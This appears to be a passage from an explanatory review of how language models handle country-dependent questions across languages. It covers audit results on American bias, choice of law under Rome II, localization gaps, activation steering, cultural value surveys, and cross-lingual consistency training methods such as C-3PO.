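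The bias was only 0.052 for the questions labeled "Law", but that group has just three questions, on fines for jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray. Other legal questions, on the drinking age, the minimum age for a driver's license and the length of parental leave, are in a group called "State and Country", where the bias was 0.304.

The second bias favors some countries over others that share the same language. Each country's score is its share of the model's answers divided by its share of the correct answers in the test set, so 1 is neutral. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below 1. French answers favored France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and English answers favored the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The average distance from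 1 was 0.18 for the three law questions, 0.23 for "State and Country" and 0.69 for questions about leisure and culture.

The number of speakers in a country accounted for 41% of the variation in scores between countries, and a country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher. A Bolivian who asks about her rights in Spanish is therefore at a disadvantage compared with a Mexican who types the same words.

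Even helpful local details can reach people in the wrong country. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for emotional support in six European languages. Only the German replies included a crisis line number, and the line was in Germany. A German speaker in Chicago would need a different number. The study is small, with 12 prompts and three runs per language, and one person judged the replies.

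### What this does to a vote

A vote among answers makes sense only if they address the same question. For English and Chinese answers, that means both must use the same country's rules, and the audit's figures give an upper limit on how often that happens. When the American models had to give one answer, they used American rules in 69.6% of English answers and 0.0% of Chinese answers, so no pair of translated prompts got American rules in both languages. At most 0.8% of pairs got Chinese rules in both, and at most 0.8% got the same third country's rules. The two answers therefore used the same country's rules in at most 1.6% of pairs. The same calculation gives at most 7.3% for the Chinese models.

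Some ballots named no country, so the rest of the pairs didn't all conflict. But the American models named a single country in 91.6% of English answers and 59.6% of Chinese answers, so both ballots did so in at least 51.2% of pairs. Subtracting the 1.6% in which both named the same country leaves at least 49.6% in which they named different ones. A plain vote on those pairs would have counted one country's rule against another's.

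Adding languages doesn't solve the problem, and it can favor the United States. One LocQA question asks who the first minister of defense was, which has a different answer in nearly every country. Suppose a model answers it in 12 languages, naming the American in English and normally the local country's minister in each of the others. Each candidate then has one vote, so if the model also gives the American answer in one other language, the American wins with two votes out of 12. Suppose the chance of this in each of the 11 other languages is 6.5%, the rate at which American facts replaced local ones. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.935¹¹, or about 52%. Real errors are probably not independent, but the tendency remains. A rule requiring more than half the votes would avoid the false winner by returning no verdict.

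Matching answers across languages can also be ambiguous. If a model gives the drinking age as 21 when asked in English and in Indonesian, the two answers don't show whether it applied American law twice or the correct law of each country.

### What to do when the question names no country

An auditor can name the intended country in the prompt. In an ordinary chat, only the user knows which country is meant, and the chatbot can handle this in four ways.

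A chatbot can ask for the user's country instead of inferring it from the language of the question. *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, a system by Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), has users choose their location first and then asks about other missing facts. That suits a legal service, where almost every answer depends on the place. In a general chatbot, the same step would mostly waste people's time. Ceron and colleagues classified over a million real prompts and found that only about 2% of the requests for information were legal questions.

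A chatbot therefore needs a rule for when to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the value of information, which means comparing what an answer would be worth with the cost of asking for it. In the simplest version, let p be the probability that the default country is right, L the harm done by an answer for the wrong country, and c the cost of the extra question. Asking pays when

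(1 − p) · L > c.

If the default country is right for 90% of users, asking for the user's country is worthwhile when a wrong answer would do more than ten times as much harm as the interruption. A missed tax deadline easily meets that threshold, but a wrong start date for a television series doesn't. The threshold assumes that the user replies and the model uses the reply well. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that answering correctly after the clarification is harder than deciding whether to ask. Even when the model knows the country, it may not know that country's law, which *CrossLex* (2026) tests separately.

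Models have rarely asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous, some because they left out the place. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, even the Claude models, which asked most often, requested clarification in at most about 5% of cases. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant passages. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that look helpful, and that a clarifying question may not.

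Their models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Wang and Suresh tested newer ones but had no separate label for responses that asked for a country, so we can't tell from their figures whether the habit has changed. Prompting models to ask whenever they suspect ambiguity would lead to unnecessary questions, because most of the models in Su and Cardie's test were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones. The language of a message may also affect whether a model asks. When Baluta sent Claude a message that didn't say who "they" were, the German replies asked for details in all three runs, while the Italian replies gave advice without asking.

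The second option is to answer for one country and say which. This adds a few words and no delay, and Wang and Suresh recommend putting the statement at the start of the response. But it protects only readers who notice it, and a Bolivian who reads that an answer covers Mexico still doesn't have an answer for Bolivia.

Third, the chatbot can answer for several countries. Wang and Suresh suggest a brief comparison when the model must say something before it knows the place, but warn that long comparisons are hard to read. Someone must also choose the countries, and a list that covers France, Canada and the United States is of little use to a user in Haiti. *Location Not Found* compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models listed more answers per question, and the models whose lists grew most also showed the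 largest increases in American bias (a correlation of 0.95). The correlation comes partly from how bias is measured, since a longer list has more chances to include the American answer.

The chatbot can also infer the country from the user's location, using an IP address or the phone's settings. It then doesn't have to ask the user, and it avoids the most common mistake, since most people ask about the place where they live. But the user gives up some privacy, and Ceron and colleagues warn more generally against building assumptions about users from limited cues. This method also fails for travelers and for anyone asking on behalf of a parent abroad.

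A chatbot can combine these options. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A reply that states one deadline for everybody fails because deadlines depend on the jurisdiction, and a flat refusal to discuss housing law fails because it doesn't help the tenant. The reply that passes offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, then asks for the tenant's location and the date of the complaint before naming a deadline. Asking for the apartment's location would be more exact, because the law of that place normally applies and the tenant may be writing from somewhere else.

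### When the user's location is the wrong frame

After an accident abroad, the governing law can differ from what either the user's language or location would suggest. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, determines which country's law decides who pays for an injury or other damage when no contract covers it. By default, Article 4 applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. If the person who allegedly caused the damage and the person who suffered it both have their habitual residence in the same country at the time, that country's law applies instead. Other provisions can change the result, but these two rules are enough for a simple case.

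Suppose an Irish woman who lives in Lyon goes skiing in Austria, where another skier runs into her and breaks her leg. She asks a chatbot in English whether she can claim compensation. The answer depends on where the other skier lives.

| Home of the other skier | Governing law | Guess from her location on the day | Guess from her location once home | Likely guess from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
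| Austria | Austrian | Austrian (right) | French (wrong) | American (wrong) |
| France | French | Austrian (wrong) | French (right) | American (wrong) |

The user's location gives the right law in two of the four cases, and the same woman can get a right answer if she asks on the slope and a wrong one if she asks a week later. Wages that she loses in France don't make French law apply, because the regulation disregards the countries where indirect consequences occur. The regulation's preamble, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds that for a personal injury the country of damage is the one where the person was hurt.

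The governing law can be that of a country outside the EU. legalblog.ie's *Civil Wrongs Rome II*, a short summary, notes that the regulation applies in every member state except Denmark and that courts must apply whichever law it selects. If the collision had happened in Switzerland with a Swiss skier, a French court would apply Swiss law. If she sued in Switzerland, the court would start with Swiss rules for choosing a law.

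A chatbot that asked the woman only which country she was in would therefore miss the facts it needs, which are where the collision happened, where both skiers live and where she might sue. An auditor who writes "under Austrian law" into the prompt has already chosen the law, so the test covers only the model's answers about Austrian liability. To test the choice of law, the auditor can give the model the facts, say that a French court will hear the case and ask which country's law applies. The answer should be the same in every language, because Rome II does not take the language of the question into account.

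## Naming the country in a question about culture

Writing "under Austrian law" into a prompt helps only if the model then answers for Austria. Bui and colleagues found that changing the country in a model's persona barely changed its opinions, which is a reason to doubt that it will. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, had better results when they gave five GPT models survey questions about values. When the prompt named no country, the answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country led the models to reproduce many, but not all, of the real differences between countries. The researchers used only English prompts, however, and warn that the results may depend on this. Two later studies, one mostly on everyday facts and the other on values, varied the language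 as well as the country.

### "I live in Turkey"

Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, but when the question adds "in Japan", it answers green. The model has the Japanese fact, but asking in Japanese alone doesn't bring it out. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this the explicit–implicit localization gap. A prompt is explicit if it states the country and implicit if the language is the only clue.

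They measured the gap with nearly 12,000 multiple-choice items for the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. Each item has two options, one of them American. The items come in four groups:

- which of two common first names is more likely to be the user's, such as Sergey or Bill
- which of two large cities the user probably lives in, such as Chicago or Istanbul
- questions on food, traditions and laws, written by OpenAI's model o1-preview, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common drink "around here"
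- questions from CulturalBench, an existing test set, with the country names removed

The explicit version begins with "I live in" and the country. The gap is

P(right answer | English question with the country) − P(right answer | local-language question without it).

Across seven models the gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Aya-8B in Bengali, even though Aya's developers built it for multilingual use. Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2's gap was 35 points at 9 billion parameters and 22 at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1's was 37 points at 8 billion and 20 at 70 billion.

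The formula changes both the language and whether the country is stated, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of stating the country. The American items isolate it because both versions are in English. Gemma 2 9B chose the American option 59.9% of the time when the country wasn't stated and 89.5% of the time when it was. The researchers also ran a version with five options, each from a different country, where guessing would give 20%. Gemma scored 23.3% for France without the country stated and 86.0% with it.

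The implicit scores are harder to interpret, because an answer to a French prompt counts as correct only if it fits France. "Which of these is my name?" has no right answer until the user says more, and GPT-4o declined to answer 32% of the name questions and 64% of the city questions that named no country. The scores count this as a failure, though it would be sensible in a chat. The explicit scores matter more for the conditioned rule, because they show that a small model from 2024 follows a stated country on almost nine out of ten easy questions.

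When Veselovsky and colleagues began the question with a single word that only hinted at a country, such as "baklava", "Istanbul" or "lira", the gap became much smaller for every model and language. A tester who writes "under German law" but leaves the rent in lira therefore gives the model two conflicting clues.

### Where the country takes effect inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations, the numbers that represent the text so far. Veselovsky and colleagues studied activations in Gemma 2 9B by copying them from one prompt into another, a technique called activation patching.

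One English prompt gives "1. George" and "2. Sergey" as options for a common name "here", and the model picks George. The Russian translation labels the same names A and B. The researchers ran the Russian prompt, took the activations at its last position after a particular layer, and inserted them at the same layer of the English run. If the model still answered 1, the inserted activations had not changed its answer. If it answered B, it had copied the Russian answer. If it answered 2, it had taken on the Russian setting while still answering the English question.

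Transplants at early layers had little effect, and those at late layers copied the letter. In between, the probability of the local answer rose at about layer 23 and dropped at about layer 30. The pattern was the same but the effect was stronger when the transplanted prompt named the country. The prompt language and a named country therefore seem to act at the same stage of the computation.

The researchers then tried to produce the effect without any prompt. They averaged the activations for prompts with "I live in Turkey", subtracted the average for the same prompts without it, and added the difference v to the activations while the model was answering a new question:

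new activation = old activation + α · v,

where α sets the strength. On the city questions, the share of local answers rose from 42.6% to 68.5% with vectors made from English prompts and to 79.7% with vectors made from translated ones. Simply naming the country in the prompt gave 100%. On the other three groups the vectors added between 2 and 13 points. Vectors made from English prompts also worked in the other languages, and vectors made from the name questions worked on the other subjects.

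If a stated country activates much the same representation in every language, answers under one frame should agree more often, as the conditioned rule requires. But a mistake in the model's representation of Turkey would then appear in the answers in every language. The steered texts contain such mistakes. Asked to describe a traditional dance, the model described the dabke, which comes from the Levant, when steered with the Turkish vector, and Bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in India, when steered with the Bangladeshi vector. These are single examples, and an ordinary prompt that names Turkey might do better.

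### Naming a country in surveys of values

Values are a harder test than names and cities, because people in one country disagree about them. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Of these questions, 39 came from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries on subjects such as religion, politics and sexual morals. The other 24 came from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, a questionnaire used mostly in business research that gives each country six scores, including one for individualism. The study paired 11 countries with one language each and collected 332,640 answers.

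The prompts asked the model to reply as a human in the local language, or as a person from the named country in either the local language or English. A fourth version gave no perspective, but the researchers dropped it from most of the analysis because the models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as unimportant because an AI doesn't need any.

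Changing the language moved the answers about as much as naming a country did. To check whether the answers moved in the right direction, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn correlated them with survey respondents' average answers. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The first two columns of figures show how well the models reproduced the differences between countries on the same question. The last column shows how well a model's answers for one country matched that country's pattern across different questions.

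| Perspective in the prompt | Prompt language | Between countries, Hofstede scores | Between countries, World Values Survey | Within the target country, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | Local | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| A person from the country | Local | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| A person from the country | English | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Naming the country improved the match on every measure. Also using the local language made the match worse on two measures and barely better on the third. The better language varied by country, which is a reason to ask in both. On the last column's measure, local-language prompts did better for China (0.53 against 0.43) and India (0.33 against 0.20), while English prompts did better for Egypt and Russia.

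The results differed widely between countries, which the averages do not show. All ten models gave answers that resembled those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and naming another country only partly changed this. When an English prompt asked for an Indian perspective, the answers had a correlation of 0.20 with those of Indian respondents and 0.72 with those of Americans. For a Turkish perspective, the correlations were 0.32 with Turkish respondents and 0.72 with Americans. Asking for an Arab perspective produced answers closer to those of Indian respondents, with a correlation of 0.57, than asking for an Indian perspective did.

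The models also understated how much countries disagree about morals. A correlation doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences. One measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, it was 0.59 for people and at most 0.29 for the models, and on abortion it was 0.45 for people and at most 0.18 for the models.

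Locale-conditioned aggregation would miss much of this. If a model asked to answer as an Indian gives the same American-sounding reply in English and in Hindi, its answers match each other and the ones it gives as an American, so the rule flags nothing. The tester has to compare the answers with the survey to see the problem.

A model's answers can also differ between languages because the translated questions differ in meaning. The English survey asks about casual sex. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version about sex outside marriage. A model that answers these three questions differently may be consistent. Even official translations therefore need checking before a tester counts a disagreement as an error.

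### Training on one country's questions in two languages

BLEnD, a benchmark that Myung and colleagues published in 2024, tests everyday knowledge of different cultures. It has about 52,600 question-and-answer pairs on 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. It covers each place in both English and the local language, so a tester can keep the frame fixed and change only the language.

The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.68% on Ethiopia in English and 4.24% in Amharic. English prompts did better for 11 of the 14 places where English isn't the local language, all except Spain, Mexico and South Korea. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen designed the method in *Cross-Lingual Consensus* to reduce such gaps. It is a small working example of the conditioned rule, since it pairs each question with one country and combines the answers from the two languages into one.

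Llama writes questions from collections of statements about customs and identifies the country and main language of each. Google Translate then produces the local-language version. The paper doesn't say whether every question names the country. If some don't, the language again becomes the clue to which country is meant, and the two prompts may not share a frame.

To find which language gives the more uniform answers, and so supplies the training target, the method draws N answers in each and computes

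C = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ cos(e(aᵢ), e(aⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j.

Here e(a) is a list of numbers that another model produces to represent the meaning of answer a, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. C is the average similarity over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of answers.

Suppose three Korean answers have pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and three English answers have 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. C is 0.90 for Korean and 0.75 for English, so the method chooses Korean. It then picks the Korean answer most similar on average to the other two, which is the one in the pairs scoring 0.95 and 0.90. Finally, the model learns from a short dialogue in which it gives one of its old English answers, criticizes it and gives the translated Korean answer.

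With only two languages, there is no majority when the answers differ, so the method uses stability to decide. This assumes similarity scores are comparable across the two languages. If the scoring model handles Amharic poorly, it might rate unrelated Amharic answers as similar and make them look more stable than they are.

Soegeng and colleagues trained Llama on 5,007 cultural questions and 1,668 general ones, then tested it on BLEnD. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the places.

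| Place and local language | Cultural training questions | English before | English after | Local before | Local after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Spanish | 1,269 (with Mexico) | 52.67 | 61.62 | 62.90 | 72.28 |
| China, Chinese | 883 | 62.66 | 66.46 | 60.13 | 55.70 |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 91 | 40.68 | 44.70 | 4.24 | 1.69 |
| Northern Nigeria, Hausa | 72 | 35.38 | 38.90 | 24.62 | 21.32 |
| Assam, Assamese | 1 | 42.56 | 47.38 | 16.56 | 13.42 |
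| West Java, Sundanese | 1 | 37.55 | 45.20 | 28.60 | 25.11 |
| United Kingdom, English | 0 | 78.95 | 82.24 | 78.95 | 82.24 |
| Average of all 16 places | 5,007 | 53.56 | 58.93 | 45.72 | 45.87 |

Accuracy on English prompts improved for all 16 places. The average gain is 5.37 points in the table but 5.03 in the abstract. Accuracy on local-language prompts barely rose on average, and the small gain comes from counting English as the local language of the United Kingdom and the United States. Without those two, average accuracy fell by about 0.2 points, with drops in nine of the remaining 14 places.

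Scarce training data may explain the losses in Assamese, Sundanese and Hausa, as Soegeng and colleagues argue, but the largest loss was in Chinese, which had 883 questions. The amount of data doesn't explain the English gains either. Accuracy in English rose by 7.65 points on West Java, which had a single training question, and by 3.29 points on the United Kingdom, which had none. Some of the improvement must therefore be general. For instance, the model may have learned to give short, specific answers that score well on the benchmark.

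When the researchers picked the training target at random instead of by stability, English accuracy still rose to 55.86%, so choosing the more stable language accounts for about 3 of the 5.4 points gained. For local-language prompts, accuracy was about the same with random targets (45.92%) as with stable ones (45.87%). The training also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about a point. The method therefore mostly helps people who ask about other cultures in English, while an Ethiopian who asks about Ethiopia in Amharic is slightly worse off.

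### Does a country label bring out stereotypes?

One objection to naming the country is that the model may answer with a caricature. In the survey study, Gemini, asked for an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, asked to reply as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade".

Veselovsky and colleagues tested this more systematically with 24 writing tasks, such as a bedtime story or a poem about a lighthouse. They generated 30 texts per task, with and without the sentence about where the user lives, and measured how similar the texts were to each other. Naming the country made the texts more alike for all five models, though the increases were small. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it rose from 0.317 to 0.324, an increase about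 the size of the measurement error.

GPT-4o compared pairs of Gemma's texts and picked the more stereotypical one. It almost never picked texts whose prompts named no country, which scored 0.011 or less in every language. Texts whose prompts named one scored between 0.125 in Bengali and 0.403 in English. But GPT-4o also judged these texts more faithful to the culture in all five languages, so naming the country added both accurate detail and clichés. The near-zero scores partly reflect texts with nothing local in them, such as poems about lighthouses, which can hardly be stereotypical. People from the five countries might disagree with GPT-4o's judgments.

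Steering the activations instead of naming the country gave less stereotypical texts in all five languages except French. But it produced the local answer less often, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

How much the objection matters depends on what the prompt asks for. Adding "I live in Turkey" to a request for a lighthouse poem can only add decoration, but the drinking age is a number that depends on the country. The risk is greatest when a prompt tells the model to reply as a Dutch person, since that encourages it to portray a typical one. Asking about Dutch law or what share of Dutch people approve of something might avoid this, but neither study compared the two kinds of wording.

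### When a country is too broad

The other objection is that a country isn't a culture. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn call their use of countries for cultures "a gross simplification" and note that members of a society don't always share its values. Their comparison uses each country's average answer, which may be nobody's actual answer. If half of a population rates divorce 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that answers 5.5 in every language matches the country's average perfectly.

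When a question about values names a country, taking the most common answer can hide the views of a minority there, much as plain majority voting across countries hides the views of a whole country. This is less of a problem for law, because a statute applies to the majority and the minority alike. For values, a tester could instead ask the model what share of the population holds each view, and check whether those shares agree across languages.

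BLEnD treats some regions separately, which shows how much a country label can hide. In English, Llama scored 55.42% on Indonesia before the extra training but only 37.55% on West Java, a part of Indonesia. A good score for the country is therefore weak evidence that the model serves Sundanese speakers well. The label probably also contributed to the shortage of training questions for West Java and Assam, which ended up with one each. The method in *Cross-Lingual Consensus* assigns each question to a country and a main language, so a question about a Sundanese wedding is likely to count as Indonesian and one about Assam as Indian.

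A prompt can name a country as a residence ("I live in Germany") or as an origin ("reply as a Turkish person"). These differ for emigrants, such as a Turkish family in Berlin, and the right one to use depends on the question. Where the family lives determines the age at which their children must start school, but probably not what they cook at the end of Ramadan. The tester can put both facts in the prompt, or name a community instead of a country.

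It is uncertain whether models follow such narrower descriptions, and the earlier tests that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn review had mixed results. Santurkar and colleagues added details such as a person's demographic group to prompts with American survey questions. This brought the answers only slightly closer to the group's and left the differences between groups in place. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, using personas with a region, social class and level of education, and found that the match improved for people from underrepresented backgrounds. Both tests used models that are now old.

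Narrower frames also make answers harder to check, because testers need reliable information about each group, and surveys don't always provide it even for a whole country. In Egypt, the World Values Survey didn't include the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, so testers can't use it to check a model's answer about Egyptians' views on that, let alone the views of Copts in Cairo.

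## C-3PO: training a model to agree with itself for a fixed user

Even when a prompt states whose customs the answer should follow, the answer may change with the language of the question. For example, when asked about literature, a model told that the user is British may name Shakespeare if the question is in English and Cervantes if it is in Spanish. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) treat this as a failure to follow instructions. Their remedy, C-3PO (Cross-lingual Cultural Consistent Preference Optimisation), takes a vote among a model's own answers in eight languages and trains the model on the winning answer.

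### Agreeing with itself and following the user

Let u be the user's persona, which here means a nationality, and let M(u, x, l) be the model's answer to question x in language l. The model is inconsistent if there are two languages l₁ and l₂ for which

M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂).

Only differences in meaning count, not wording. If the persona is the frame, these are disagreements within a frame, so the same things are errors under this definition and the conditioned rule.

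A model can pass this test and still ignore the user. BLEnD, the benchmark of everyday knowledge, has a question about common snacks for preschool children. Its options, with the places BLEnD links them to, are finger-shaped biscuits (North Korea), jam sandwiches (Algeria), semolina (Assam) and toast (Greece). The table shows invented answers to a user from Algeria.

| Answer in Arabic | Answer in English | Consistent? | Follows the persona? |
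|---|---|---|---|
| Jam sandwiches | Jam sandwiches | Yes | Yes |
| Toast | Toast | Yes | No |
| Jam sandwiches | Toast | No | Only in Arabic |
| Semolina | Toast | No | No |

Resck and colleagues therefore measure consistency and persona adherence separately. They also distinguish consistency from accuracy. A model can answer 60% of questions correctly in each of two languages, but if it never gets the same question wrong in both, its answers agree on only 20% of questions.

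The test prompt doesn't quite match the definition, which concerns who the user is. The prompt begins "You are a person from Mexico", which tells the model whom to play. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) treats describing the user and assigning the model a persona as different conditions, and adds a third in which the model predicts how a person from the country would answer. A chatbot told that its user is Mexican might reasonably give its own view on a question of taste, but one playing a Mexican person shouldn't.

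### Measuring agreement among eight languages

The simplest score is the share of language pairs that give the same answer, but a model that always picks option A would get 100%. Leaving out invalid answers can also make an erratic model look consistent.

Fleiss's kappa deals with the model that always picks A. It was designed for several people sorting the same items into categories, and here the languages take the place of the people. With N questions and n languages, let nᵢⱼ be the number of languages that give answer j to question i. The observed agreement is

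Pₒ = 1 / (N · n · (n − 1)) · Σ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1), summed over all questions i and answers j.

The agreement expected by chance is

Pₑ = Σ pⱼ², summed over all answers j,

where pⱼ is the share of all N · n responses that gave answer j. The score is then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Fleiss's kappa equals 1 when all languages always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If every answer is the same letter, Pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined, so Resck and colleagues set the score to 0. Their version, Singleton Fleiss's kappa, also puts each invalid answer in its own category, so it never counts as agreeing with another answer.

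Suppose a model answers four questions in three languages.

| Question | English | Spanish | Korean | Pairs that agree, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 3 |
| 2 | B | B | C | 1 |
| 3 | C | C | C | 3 |
| 4 | A | B | invalid | 0 |

Seven of the 12 pairs agree, so Pₒ is 0.583. Of the 12 answers, four are A, three are B, four are C and one is invalid, which gives

Pₑ = (4² + 3² + 4² + 1²) / 12² = 42 / 144 ≈ 0.292.

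The score is (0.583 − 0.292) / (1 − 0.292) ≈ 0.41. If the tester had dropped question 4 because of the invalid answer, the score would have been 0.65.

The correction for chance is based on the letters a model picks, not the countries its answers come from. BLEnD orders its options differently from question to question, so a model that always gave the American answer would pick different letters and could score a perfect 1 while ignoring every persona.

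### From eight answers to eight training pairs

Resck and colleagues started with 393 BLEnD questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. Most questions appear several times with different options, giving 1,980 multiple-choice items per language. The team used 1,394 items for training, 195 for choosing settings and 391 for testing, and kept all versions of a question in the same one of these three sets.

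GPT-5.2 removed the country from each question, so that "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?" It also translated the options from English. GPT-5.4 then checked 240 samples, and the researchers reviewed everything it rejected. Of the 240, 1.7% still named a country and 7.1% had a translation flaw. Most of the flaws were small, but some could make answers in two languages appear to disagree when the model had been consistent.

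C-3PO then builds its training data as follows:

1. The model answers each training item in all eight languages.
2. The option that most languages chose becomes the consensus. At least two languages must have chosen it and no other option may tie with it. Invalid answers don't count.
3. Every language gets a training pair with the consensus as the preferred answer. If the language had given a different answer, that answer is the rejected one. If the language had already agreed or had given an invalid answer, the rejected answer is another option picked at random.
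4. The method discards some items so that the corrections don't fall too heavily on a few languages.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, in batches that contain one question in all eight languages.

The snack question can also be asked without a country, as in this example with invented votes. The model answers toast in Greek, English, Spanish and Korean, jam sandwiches in Arabic and Persian, and semolina in Indonesian. Its Chinese answer is invalid. Toast wins with four votes, so it is preferred to jam sandwiches in the Arabic pair and to semolina in the Indonesian pair. In the Greek pair, toast is preferred to something chosen at random, which reinforces the model's existing Greek answer.

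Most of the training data consists of pairs like the Greek one. Only 32% of the pairs for Qwen-2.5-3B came from languages in which the model had diverged from the consensus or given an invalid answer, compared with 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16% for Gemma-2-27B, the most consistent of the three. The balancing in step 4 worked well for Gemma, which had between 162 and 206 such pairs per language, but less well for Qwen, which had 502 in Greek and 278 in Spanish.

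CALM (Wang et al.) also trains on a vote, but its questions each have one correct answer, so the most common answer is at least evidence of the truth. The snack question has no correct answer once the country is removed.

### How much more the languages agreed

The table gives kappa on the test items for all eight languages together. "Few-shot" means the prompt begins with 16 example answers. "Steering" adds a vector for the persona to the model's activations, as Veselovsky and colleagues did. Figures for methods that use personas are averages over eight nationalities.

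| Model | Original | Few-shot | Steering | Persona in prompt | C-3PO | C-3PO with persona in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.351 | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.436 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.484 | 0.473 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.664 |

C-3PO raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10 over the original models and beat the average of every other method. The example answers barely helped the largest model and mainly made Llama repeat itself. With the examples, Llama had higher raw agreement (0.626) than after C-3PO (0.615), but lower kappa.

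However, the gain of 0.07 to 0.10 is for prompts without a persona, and the definition of inconsistency requires one. The fair comparison is between results with the persona in the prompt, where kappa rose by 0.085 for Qwen, 0.049 for Llama and 0.046 for Gemma. These smaller gains are probably real, because the scores moved by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the team retrained the models for a later experiment.

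By itself, stating the persona raised kappa by only 0.015 for Qwen and Llama and 0.037 for Gemma. The persona's nationality also mattered, with Llama scoring 0.468 for an American persona and 0.396 for an Indonesian one. Even after C-3PO, Qwen gave the same persona the same answer in all eight languages on only 15% of the items, Llama on 24% and Gemma on 46%. An auditor who applied the conditioned rule to these models would have many disagreements to investigate.

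Agreement was lower among the five languages with less text on the web (0.271 for the original Qwen) than among English, Chinese and Spanish (0.461). Resck and colleagues don't claim that the amount of text is the cause, since these languages also differ in script, family and translation quality.

The training carried over to questions without options, which the models answered in a short phrase. Fixed word lists sorted the phrases into categories, and a phrase that matched nothing counted as a disagreement. C-3PO improved kappa in 29 of 30 comparisons across models and groups of languages, though only 12 of the gains were statistically significant and eight of those were for Gemma. Without a persona, kappa rose from 0.237 to 0.283 for Gemma and from 0.069 to 0.079 for Qwen. Agreement remained low, partly because giving the same answer without options is much harder than picking it from a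 list of four, and partly because the word lists miss some answers that mean the same thing.

### What Llama lost

Persona adherence is the share of answers that match the persona's country. The team also ran the original BLEnD questions, which name their country, to see whether the models had lost knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Adherence before | Adherence after | BLEnD before, 8 training countries | BLEnD after, 8 training countries | BLEnD before, other countries | BLEnD after, other countries |
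|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 43.1 | 69.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 58.4 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 65.7 | 63.3 |

Guessing among four options would give roughly 25% adherence, so Llama lost more than a quarter of its lead over guessing. In the same tests with personas, its kappa rose from 0.424 to 0.473. Its answers agreed more often across languages but matched the stated country less often, so a tester who looked only at agreement would have recorded an improvement.

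Resck and colleagues suspect that the training harmed Llama most because its answers already depended most on the prompt language. They checked what answer each model would have given after each layer. In Llama, answers typical of the country associated with the prompt language became much more common around layers 22 to 25 of 32. Across all of Llama's layers, a country's answers gained 4.4 percentage points more in its own language than in the others, compared with 3.2 points in Gemma and 1.9 in Qwen. Forcing the languages to agree may therefore have disturbed more of what Llama uses to tell countries apart. Another possible explanation is that Llama officially supports only two of the eight languages. Both explanations are guesses, since the comparison covers only three models.

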